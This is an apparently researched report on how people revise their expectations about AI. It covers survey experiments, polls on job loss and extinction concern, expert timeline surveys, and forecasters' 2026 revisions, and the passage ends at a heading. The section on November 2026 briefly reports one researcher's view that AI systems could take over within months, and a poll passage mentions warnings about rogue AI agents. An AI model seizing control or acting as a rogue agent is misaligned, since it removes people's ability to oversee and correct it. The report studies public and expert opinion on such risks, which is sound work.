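People who learn a new fact usually revise their expectations part of the way toward it, and much of the change fades within months. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on inflation. The few experiments on AI suggest that a detailed account of its risks changes opinions more than a date does, and that policy preferences change less than beliefs. The one AI experiment with a follow-up two months later found no remaining effect.

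### What a control group adds

Someone who reads a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035 and then moves their own date earlier may not have learned anything from it, because people's answers drift even without new information. Information experiments therefore compare people who read the forecast with a control group. Participants are assigned at random, so the two groups should otherwise be alike on average, and both are exposed to the same news.

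Suppose two groups initially expect AGI in 2060. One group reads a forecast of 2035 and then gives an average answer of 2052. The control group, asked again without seeing the forecast, says 2058. The readers moved eight years and the control group moved two, so the forecast accounts for six. The gap between the initial expectation and the forecast was 25 years, so the learning rate, the share of that gap the forecast closed, is 0.24. Without a control group, the estimate would have been 0.32.

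*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2021) reviews how economists run these studies and recommends asking people what they believe before showing them anything. Without those earlier answers, movements in opposite directions can cancel out in the average and go unnoticed. If half of a sample expects AGI in 2030 and half in 2070, a forecast of 2050 could move everyone ten years towards that date and leave the average unchanged.

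A difference between the groups shows that the forecast changed people's answers, but not necessarily their beliefs. Reading about AI may have brought it to mind, an effect known as priming. The number 2035 may have pulled their answers toward it, as a random number from a wheel of fortune would. Or they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

Haaland and colleagues suggest giving both groups a forecast and varying only the date, so that everyone is thinking about AI. They also suggest asking some questions that call for verbal answers, which a number can't directly anchor, and asking again a few weeks later, when numerical anchoring should have worn off, ideally in a survey that looks unrelated.

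### Inflation expectations move and then drift back

In an experiment that Haaland and colleagues review, Armantier and colleagues showed people a professional forecast of inflation over the next year. The learning rate was 0.39, meaning that people moved, on average, 39 percent of the way from their own expectation to the forecast. A person who expected 6 percent inflation and read a forecast of 2 percent would, on average, have come down to about 4.4 percent.

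Part of the revision wears off quickly. When Roth and Wohlfart gave people a professional forecast of the chance of a recession, the learning rate was 0.32 at first and 0.13 two weeks later. Someone who thought a recession was 20 percent likely and read a forecast of 35 percent would have gone up to about 25 percent and then back to 22. In another study, revisions to beliefs about house prices lasted better, with a learning rate of 0.18 at first and 0.13 two months later.

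*Monetary Policy Communications and Their Effects on Household Inflation Expectations* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, 2022) reports a much larger test, with nearly 20,000 Americans, eight kinds of information and a control group. People who saw a single statistic, such as the latest inflation rate or the Federal Reserve's inflation target, lowered their inflation forecasts by 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points on average. More than half of the difference from the control group had disappeared after three months, and all of it had disappeared after six.

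The Fed's full statement after a meeting on interest rates, which is long and technical, changed people's expectations no more than a single number did. A *USA Today* article about the same meeting was short and easy to read, but had only about half the effect. Respondents rated newspapers as less credible than friends, the government or even social media, and Coibion and colleagues think readers discounted the article because it came from a newspaper. That is discouraging for people who publish AI forecasts, which mostly reach the public through the news.

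The revisions also changed what people bought. Coibion and colleagues had scanner records of participants' purchases, and people whose inflation expectations rose because of the information spent more each month over the following half year, though they bought fewer cars and other big items.

The reason the effect faded is less clear. People may have forgotten the number, or gone back to judging inflation from the prices they see every week. Nobody sees weekly evidence about when AGI will arrive, so the effect of a forecast might last longer. But people who rarely think about AGI have little reason to remember a forecast they saw in a survey. Coibion and colleagues conclude that central banks can't rely on one-off messages, and people warning about AI probably can't either.

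### 2026, 2030 or 2060

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, political scientists at UC Merced and Syracuse University, tested whether people worry more about AI when told it will arrive sooner. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that AI could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival date of this "transformative AI" was 2026 for one group, 2030 for the second and 2060 for the third. The control group saw no timeline. The abstract of their article in *The Journal of Politics* appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

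Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for policies such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and money for retraining. The study drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think of distant events abstractly and of near ones more concretely. If the theory applies to AI, the people who read 2026 should have been the most alarmed.

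Shorter timelines generally didn't increase worry about job loss or support for any of the policies. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups that had read a text, those readers were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies.

The UC Merced news story *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that readers predicted automation somewhat sooner but didn't meaningfully change their views on when job losses would occur.

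The news story is inconsistent about worry. It first reports that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, then that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The abstract contradicts the claim about shorter timelines. It is compatible with the 2060 result, but that result could easily be due to chance.

Each group had about 610 people. Haaland and colleagues advise at least 700 per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. By the same calculation, a study with 610 per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 or more. If every text really raised worry by 0.10 standard deviations, whatever the date, each would have had roughly a 40 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result, so one out of three is about what we should expect.

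Menon and Zhang suggest that a forecast of 2060 may have seemed more credible than one of imminent disruption. Doubting the early dates would have been sensible, since AI researchers' combined forecast in Grace's 2023 survey was 2047, which is closer to 2060 than to 2030 or 2026. Haaland and colleagues also warn that people may not believe information that is too extreme. But the experiment didn't test whether people found the forecasts credible, so this explanation is a guess.

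Researchers who ran one survey experiment also call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". But people would have given much the same answers if they had distrusted the source or skimmed the text they were given, and a single survey can't track how anyone's views change. Other experiments have found beliefs about automation easier to change. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation's likely effects on the labor market. This reduced their concern, by an amount that depended on their prior beliefs. In a more recent experiment in the United States and Japan, people revised their views after reading an expert estimate of how many jobs generative AI could replace.

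The year hardly mattered, perhaps because many readers had not expected AI to match people at all. Someone who thinks no machine will ever do a nurse's job would be surprised to learn that experts expect one by 2060, and moving the date to 2030 would add little. Most Swedes surveyed in 2024 thought AI would never match people at every job. If many Americans felt the same, they learned roughly the same thing from all three texts, which would explain why reading any of them raised worry a little.

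Menon and Zhang's text was about work, which may also have limited its effect, because people were already gloomy about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people in the United States, Germany and Italy in the fall of 2024, and 66 percent of the control group expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who already expects job losses has little room to become more worried after reading a paragraph that predicts them. A forecast about losing control of AI might have more effect, since fewer people take that for granted.

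### Four hundred words for or against

A single paragraph that mentions a year may also be too weak to change people's expectations much. In May 2024, two months after Menon and Zhang's survey, about 3,000 Americans took part in an experiment in which some read a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version, titled "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", described more accurate medical diagnosis, safer streets and personalized teaching. The other covered the same subjects but emphasized what could go wrong, such as students never learning to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

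Participants answered on seven-point scales. Compared with the control group, people who read about the risks rated AI's future impact on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life 0.80 points lower, and people who read about the benefits rated it 0.40 points higher. The article about risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article about benefits didn't lower it. Reading about AI's risks also made people 0.22 points less confident that science solves problems.

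Longer messages probably change people's views more than short ones. In a study published in 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested single sentences shown with pictures. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who saw no message, 59 percent among those who saw a positive sentence, and 55 percent among those who saw a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity".

The comparison with the control group has a flaw, however. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, but this rule couldn't remove anyone from the control group, which had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group, 877 who read about risks and 829 who read about benefits. If the groups were meant to be the same size, roughly a third or more of the people assigned an article are missing from the results. The patient readers who remained may have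 different opinions from everyone else.

The comparison between the two articles is more reliable, since similar numbers of people dropped out of each group. The two groups of readers ended up 1.2 points apart on AI's future impact, a large gap on a seven-point scale. The content of the articles clearly affected readers' expectations, though the exact difference from the control group is uncertain.

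Participants gave these answers right after reading, and the answers are about whether AI's effects will be good or bad. Nobody gave a date or a probability. Someone could finish the article about risks much more pessimistic about AI's effect on schools without thinking AGI is any nearer or more likely.

### What was left two months later

Between October 10 and November 4, 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people across their three countries and randomly gave most of them a statement by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before continuing, so they had at least taken in what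 it was about.

They then answered whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, a real petition website. In the control group, 64 percent wanted intervention and 45 percent were willing to sign. The statements changed those shares as follows, in percentage points:

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
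|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want something done, but no more likely to say they would act. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3 percent did.

People whose prior beliefs clashed with a statement changed their views most. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among those who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. Learning should produce this pattern, because people who already agree with a message have no reason to revise their beliefs. None of the statements significantly changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job to technology.

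A couple of months later, 2,991 of the participants took a follow-up survey, and the groups' policy preferences no longer differed. For demand for intervention, the p-value was 0.80, meaning chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed 80 percent of the time.

Only about 750 people per group came back. A survey of that size would probably have detected the pessimistic statement's full effect of 6.7 points, but could easily have missed one that had shrunk by half. Battiston and colleagues note that Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government happened in between. But every group lived through those events, so they could have erased the differences only if they mattered much more to people than the statement had. Forgetting seems at least as likely an explanation.

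### An hour at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 attendees answered the same survey before and after the event.

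The surveys reused Grace's question about extinction or disempowerment, to which the median AI researcher had answered 5 percent, with an instruction to assume that AI companies go largely unimpeded. Before the talk, the median answer was in the 40–60 percent band. People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are not a representative sample of the public, and the survey labeled the middle band "roughly a coin flip", which may have led people with no idea to choose it.

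After the talk, the median moved up one 20-point band, to 60–80 percent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people stayed in the same band. With bands this wide, the median can move up a whole band when only a few people near the middle do.

The change depended heavily on how much people had previously heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity with AI risk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
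|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

That fits the updating formula if the newcomers were the least sure of their estimates. Their confidence also rose most, by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for all participants. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answer. This resembles the specialists and superforecasters who argued for four months without persuading each other, but ten people is a small sample.

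The familiarity question came only after the talk, so some people who had just changed their minds may have decided that they hadn't known much before. That would make newcomers look more persuadable than they are.

Of the 35 people whose estimates changed, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. If people had been ticking boxes carelessly, roughly equal numbers would have raised and lowered their estimates. The study had no control group, but very little else can have happened to the audience in an hour, so the event almost certainly changed people's answers.

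The design can't show which part of the event raised the estimates. The arguments, an hour spent thinking about catastrophe, a room full of worried people and a wish to be polite to the speaker would all have pushed estimates up. Anonymous polling reduces the social pressure but doesn't remove it. A comparison group could have heard a speaker who thinks the danger is small. If that group's estimates had also risen, the arguments would not be the explanation. Kestin and Soares also compared answers only from before and after the event, so their results don't show whether the newcomers still gave the higher figure by the summer.

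### Beliefs, worry and policy views

The results for AI suggest that beliefs, worry and policy preferences can each change without the others. Menon and Zhang's readers became a little more worried, but their forecasts and policy views stayed almost the same. The article about AI's risks changed both beliefs and policy views, but support for regulation shifted by 0.21 points, about a quarter of the 0.80-point shift in beliefs. The Harvard audience had little room to change its policy views, because 93 percent already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority.

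Haaland and colleagues describe an experiment in which accurate figures on American incomes made people 12 percentage points more likely to believe that inequality had risen, but left their policy preferences largely unchanged. Research evidence on immigration changed both beliefs and preferences. People who read that low-skilled immigrants don't harm the labor market became more optimistic about the immigrants' effect, by 17 percent of a standard deviation, and more favorable to low-skilled immigration, by 14 percent.

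The difference may have arisen because the immigration evidence countered a common objection to the policy, while the inequality figures left open whether the government could do anything about inequality. A date for transformative AI is more like the inequality figures, because someone can accept that AI will replace most workers by 2030 and still doubt that a universal basic income is affordable or that Congress would pass one. The article about risks may have affected views on regulation because it described specific harms, such as surveillance, that rules might prevent.

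Some apparent shifts in policy views may not involve any change in beliefs. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating technology companies, for redistribution and for education policies, and by similar amounts. If people had been learning from the statements, a politician promising prosperity and one predicting job losses should have moved their views in different directions. Priming explains the results better, since people who have just read three paragraphs about AI are more likely to feel that something should be done about it.

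A trial registered at Cornell University is designed to separate these effects. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three videos. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the third an unrelated idea in economics. A random half would then see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" before the questions, to test whether a reminder of AI is enough to change answers. The survey measures job expectations, views on AI regulation and views on redistribution separately.

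Fieldwork was scheduled for June 16 to 27, 2026, and the registry entry, last updated on June 18, has no results. With about 500 people per video, the trial could easily miss an effect as small as the one Menon and Zhang's texts may have had on worry.

No one seems to have run an experiment on extinction risk itself yet. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the AI researchers' estimate of 5 percent, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or no figure, then ask for their own estimates that day and again some months later. By Haaland and colleagues' estimate, each group would need to start with about 1,000 people to allow for 30 percent dropping out before the follow-up.

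## Have expectations moved as AI has advanced?

Expectations about AI have changed in sudden shifts separated by long periods of little change. Americans' concern rose sharply in 2023 and then leveled off overall, though it has kept rising among young adults. AI researchers predicted almost the same date for human-level AI in 2016 and 2022, then moved it 13 years earlier within a year. In November 2026, some professional forecasters shortened their timelines by a year or more, mainly because of one report.

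Most of this evidence comes from surveys in which a new sample answers the same question each time. They show how a group's average changed, but not whether individuals changed their minds. Even comparable averages are rare for AI, as Our World in Data points out, because most surveys are done only once. Only a few projects have surveyed the same people again.

Of the five tests for anchored expectations, the easiest to apply to repeated surveys is whether revisions are small.

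### Public concern since 2021

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. These are the percentages who said they were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
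| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

The national figure jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT spread, and has barely moved since. This stability is not strong evidence that opinions are anchored, because large shifts in different age groups have cancelled out. Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

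Movement between age brackets can't explain much of the 12-point drop in concern among 50–64-year-olds. About a fifth of that group turns over in three years, so the newcomers would have to be 60 points less concerned than the people they replaced to produce the drop.

Other polls show different trends. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who think AI does more harm than good was 40 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Comparing only 2023 and 2026 would miss the drop in between.

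In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38 to 34 percent. The simplest explanation is that many of the new pessimists previously had no opinion, but this is a guess because different people answered each poll.

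By September 2026 the figure was 53 percent, which the Quinnipiac University Poll describes as little changed. The poll followed warnings about rogue AI agents, but people can take those warnings seriously without expecting AI to do more harm in their own daily lives, so this question was unlikely to pick up a reaction.

Jobs are the subject on which these polls come closest to tracking an expectation over time. Pew Research Center found that 64 percent of Americans in 2024 expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over twenty years, and 71 percent did in 2026. Gallup asked about a ten-year horizon and found a rise from 73 to 79 percent in one year. People's views of their own prospects seem to have changed less. YouGov (2025) asked American workers four times between July 2023 and June 2025 whether they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI, and 34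 or 35 percent were each time.

Public expectations of job losses started out gloomy and have changed slowly. General concern has been less stable, rising 14 points in one year on Pew's question and 11 on Quinnipiac's.

### Liberals moved and conservatives didn't

The longest series on extinction comes from YouGov, which asks how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 46 percent in early 2023, 43 percent that November (YouGov, 2023), 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent that June. Each 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so the rise from 37 to 43 percent is only about twice its standard error. Overall, concern changed little between early 2023 and June 2025.

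Liberals' and conservatives' levels of concern then diverged. YouGov found that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives by September 2026. If small revisions are the test of anchoring, only conservatives' concern was anchored.

The conservatives' stability has at least three possible explanations. They may have considered the new evidence and found it unpersuasive, not followed it, or taken their cue from leaders who dismiss the danger. The poll can't distinguish between these, and a steady 44 percent could also result from people changing their views in opposite directions. The figure shouldn't be read as indifference, though, since 44 percent is close to half.

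The split probably opened before the news of September 2026. In March, YouGov found that 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. This evidence is indirect, because the question was worded differently and didn't name AI, and party isn't the same as ideology.

Some of the change may also come from people changing their political label rather than their view of AI. A worried person who called themselves moderate in 2023 and liberal in 2026 would raise the share of liberals who are worried. Such switching could account for a few points, but a 19-point rise would need an implausible amount of it.

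Democrats and Republicans differ much less in what they expect AI to do to the country. In June and July 2026, 41 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two parties may have similar forecasts but differ in how alarmed they are, or in how alarmed they think someone like them should sound.

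### Asking the same people twice

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,241 adults about AI's ten-year impact, and it asked the same people again about four months later. The share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −5.1 to +2.3), so there was no detectable change overall.

Individual answers were much less steady. The correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. If nobody's real view had changed, 36 percent of the variation in answers would be noise. Otherwise, some people changed their minds, in directions that roughly canceled out. The correlation for how often people had used AI in the past month was similar, at 0.66, and people's use of AI can really change in four months.

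So although the average stayed flat, low confidence among the 1,241 respondents fits the data better than settled opinions do. Someone with only a vague idea of how AI will affect the country might choose "somewhat negative" in March and "equal" in July without having learned anything.

Inattention is a weaker explanation, because opposition among the same people to new data centers in their own area rose by 12.5 points over those four months. It is easier to have an opinion on a data center that might be built nearby than on how AI will affect a whole country over ten years.

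LEAP, the expert panel, provides the best repeated measurement of a long-run expectation about AI. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and the rise of humans is at level 10. Panelists spread their probability across the levels, and these are the averages:

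| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert would raise their average by 0.20 by moving 10 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 9, a modest revision for nine months. Superforecasters moved about twice as far. The gap between them and the experts shrank from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between the experts and the public grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

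Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within one point of their first forecast, though one point is a wide margin on a scale where it separates credit cards from electricity. Another 15 percent (about 40 people) rose by more than a point and 11 percent (about 29) fell by more than a point, a difference that chance could easily produce. So most of the rise in the averages presumably came from people who moved by less than a point.

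Small revisions can still change which outcome a person thinks most likely. Among matched experts, the share who gave the highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38 to 53 percent. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

Experts' expectations on this question therefore seem slow to change, and superforecasters' somewhat less so. There is a good case that this reflects considered judgment, because panelists write down their reasons, and the superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress more than the experts, revised more.

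The public's expectation looks anchored, but the cause is harder to identify. LEAP's public participants spend about half an hour on each survey, so they aren't answering carelessly, though they may pay little attention to AI between surveys. The Institute doesn't report how many members of the public answered both times, so the +0.07 may partly come from comparing different people.

For an earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 AI researchers who had answered Grace's 2016 survey. They did this in 2019, received 84 replies, and could match 49 of them to usable answers from 2016. Taken together, these 49 researchers had given a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062 in the first survey, and by 2076 in the second.

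The 49 researchers' expected wait grew from 46 years to 57 over three years. The shift wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few people. If it was real, it went in what most people would now consider the wrong direction. If it was noise, these researchers' long-run dates can drift by more than a decade for no reason, and it would be odd to call such beliefs anchored just because a larger group's average looks steady.

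### Expert timelines from 2012 to 2026

Surveys of this kind go back at least to the early 1970s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in which 17 percent expected AI at the level of an adult human in 20 years, 19 percent in 50, and 25 percent in more than 50. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41 percent of the 123 people who answered thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent said they never would.

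Müller and Bostrom ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. The table sets their result beside later ones:

| Survey | What AI has to do | Even chance by | Years away, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human | 2060 | 41 |
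| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Same as 2016 | 2060 | 37 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same as 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Non-physical work better than a 90th-percentile professional | 2050, if it happens this century | 24 |

The 21-year jump between the first two rows probably comes from differences between the surveys rather than from anyone changing their mind. Müller and Bostrom asked about most professions, while Grace asked about every task. Of the 170 responses Müller and Bostrom counted, 72 came from people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose median was 2040. The median among the 100 most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied, was 2050. The results also depend on how answers are combined. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave very distant years.

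Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster at "25 years or so" no matter when people are asked, so the predicted date would keep moving later. The surveys in the table don't fit this pattern very well, since the predicted wait ranges from 24 to 45 years.

Researchers' general forecast barely moved from 2016 to 2022. The expected year went from 2061 to 2060, even though GPT-3 was released in that period. This is anchoring in Bernanke's sense, and it is more striking because researchers did change their forecasts for near-term milestones. In 2016 they gave an even chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059. By 2019, as Zhang and colleagues found, they had brought that date forward 25 years to 2034, with no significant change in their general forecast.

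Researchers in 2019 had evidently noticed AI's progress in writing, since they forecast an earlier date for an AI-written bestseller. They may have judged that fluent writing is weak evidence that machines can do everything else, which is a reasonable position, or they may never have connected the two forecasts. Researchers' median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell slightly, from 5 percent in 2016 to 2 percent in 2019. Grace and colleagues found 5 percent again in 2023.

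Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and their forecast for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. In both cases the expected wait shrank by about a third, from 37 years to 24 for high-level machine intelligence and from 142 years to 93 for automating all occupations. Researchers may have concluded that AI was advancing faster in general and shortened all their timelines in proportion.

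Forecasts for near-term milestones moved much less. Across the 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, the expected date moved an average of one year earlier, and for 11 of them it moved later. The year with a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2029 to 2027. The long-run forecast, which had earlier not responded to near-term evidence, now moved far more than the near-term forecasts did. The 2023 survey came after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Pew recorded its 14-point jump in public concern the same year, so experts and the public may both have been reacting to those launches.

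Nobody can say how many individual researchers changed their minds in 2023, because the two waves sampled different people. Grace's team also drew the 2023 sample from six publication venues instead of two, but found this made no notable difference.

LEAP's 2026 median of 2050 is no earlier than the 2023 figure of 2047, but this does not necessarily mean that experts stopped updating, because LEAP includes economists and policy researchers and defines AGI differently. Its date also applies only if AGI arrives this century, to which the median expert gives an 80 percent chance. For an overall chance of 50 percent, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which falls about halfway between the panel's 50 percent year of 2050 and its 75 percent year of 2065, or around 2057. Grace's curves assume that every respondent's probability eventually reaches 100 percent, so the fairest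 LEAP date to compare with 2047 is probably between 2050 and 2057.

### November 2026

A small group of forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), revised their timelines sharply in November 2026. In a note they added later, they explain that 2027 was their single most likely year when they published the scenario, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

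The group's forecasts first moved later and then earlier. At the start of 2026, the lead author Daniel Kokotajlo gave late 2029 as his median for AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers, and his colleague Eli Lifland gave early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The reasons included a new estimate that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling faster. Kokotajlo also cut the length of tasks he thought such a system would need to handle from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

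By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's timelines had become only slightly shorter, and they wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they felt somewhat more confident.

Three months later they changed their forecasts a great deal. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. (They presumably calculated this as 2 to the power 0.8, which is 1.74.) In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

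Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors all now expect an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo had previously given such an AI an even chance of arriving before 2029. The change is larger for Lifland, who in April hadn't expected AI to replace even software engineers until mid-2030.

A large revision is the right response to something you thought was less than 4 percent likely, if the evidence for it is reliable. METR's estimate covers a single company, and the low end of its range implies a speedup of about 1.2 instead of 1.7, which would have been much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated from other data, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does, and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate, so they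 are less independent than they look. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the topic was urgent, and that there may be modeling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

The sequence can also help show whether a forecaster is learning fast enough. If a forecast reflects everything the forecaster knows, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that the forecaster keeps giving new evidence too little weight. The AI Futures Project shortened its timelines three times in 2026, in April, August and November. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence.

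Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. In the same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many more reactions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

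Mowshowitz also lists many skeptics, and collections like this one probably overstate how many people changed their forecasts, because someone who hasn't changed their mind has less reason to announce it. Those who did were often reacting to the same METR report and to each other, so their new dates are not independent evidence. LEAP's AGI question dates from the spring, six months before the report, so it can't show whether the wider group of experts has done the same.

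This small group's timelines are clearly unanchored, which is mostly a good thing for forecasters whose job is to follow the evidence. The stability of their timelines in August also reflected considered judgment, backed by a published model, but the authors abandoned that judgment within three months.

### Mathematicians

MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

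No other group in this section reports as widespread a change in as short a time as mathematicians. They can see AI's progress in their daily work and judge for themselves whether a proof is good. They also have a lot to lose, which gives them a reason to keep up. Most workers have neither this direct evidence nor this incentive, which may partly explain why the share of American workers concerned about their own jobs stayed at about 35 percent for two years.

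This evidence is weaker than a repeated survey would be, because the mathematicians answered only once and described how their own views had changed. People who feel gloomy in October may remember being more hopeful in July than they were, and those most worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. The answers also don't show whether someone's estimated chances fell from 60 percent to 55 or to 5. Asking the same 268 people for a percentage now and in a year would show how far they moved and whether the change lasted.

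The 70 percent figure also doesn't reflect the largest shock, because almost all of the mathematicians answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results.

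## How can AI risk be communicated without misleading people?

Someone who wants to describe AI risk without misleading people should give a number and explain whose estimate it is, exactly what it covers, and how much other informed people disagree. This usually makes a message a little less persuasive. Most communication research measures persuasion, so some of its advice is wrong for someone who wants readers to have accurate beliefs.

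*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* distinguishes throughout between persuading people and informing them. Persuasion succeeds if people believe or do what the communicator wanted, while informing succeeds if they understand the evidence and can use it in their own decisions. A leaflet that doubled everyone's estimate of extinction risk would succeed as persuasion, but whether it succeeded in informing people would depend on whether their estimates had been too low, which nobody knows.

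### Numbers, words and comparisons

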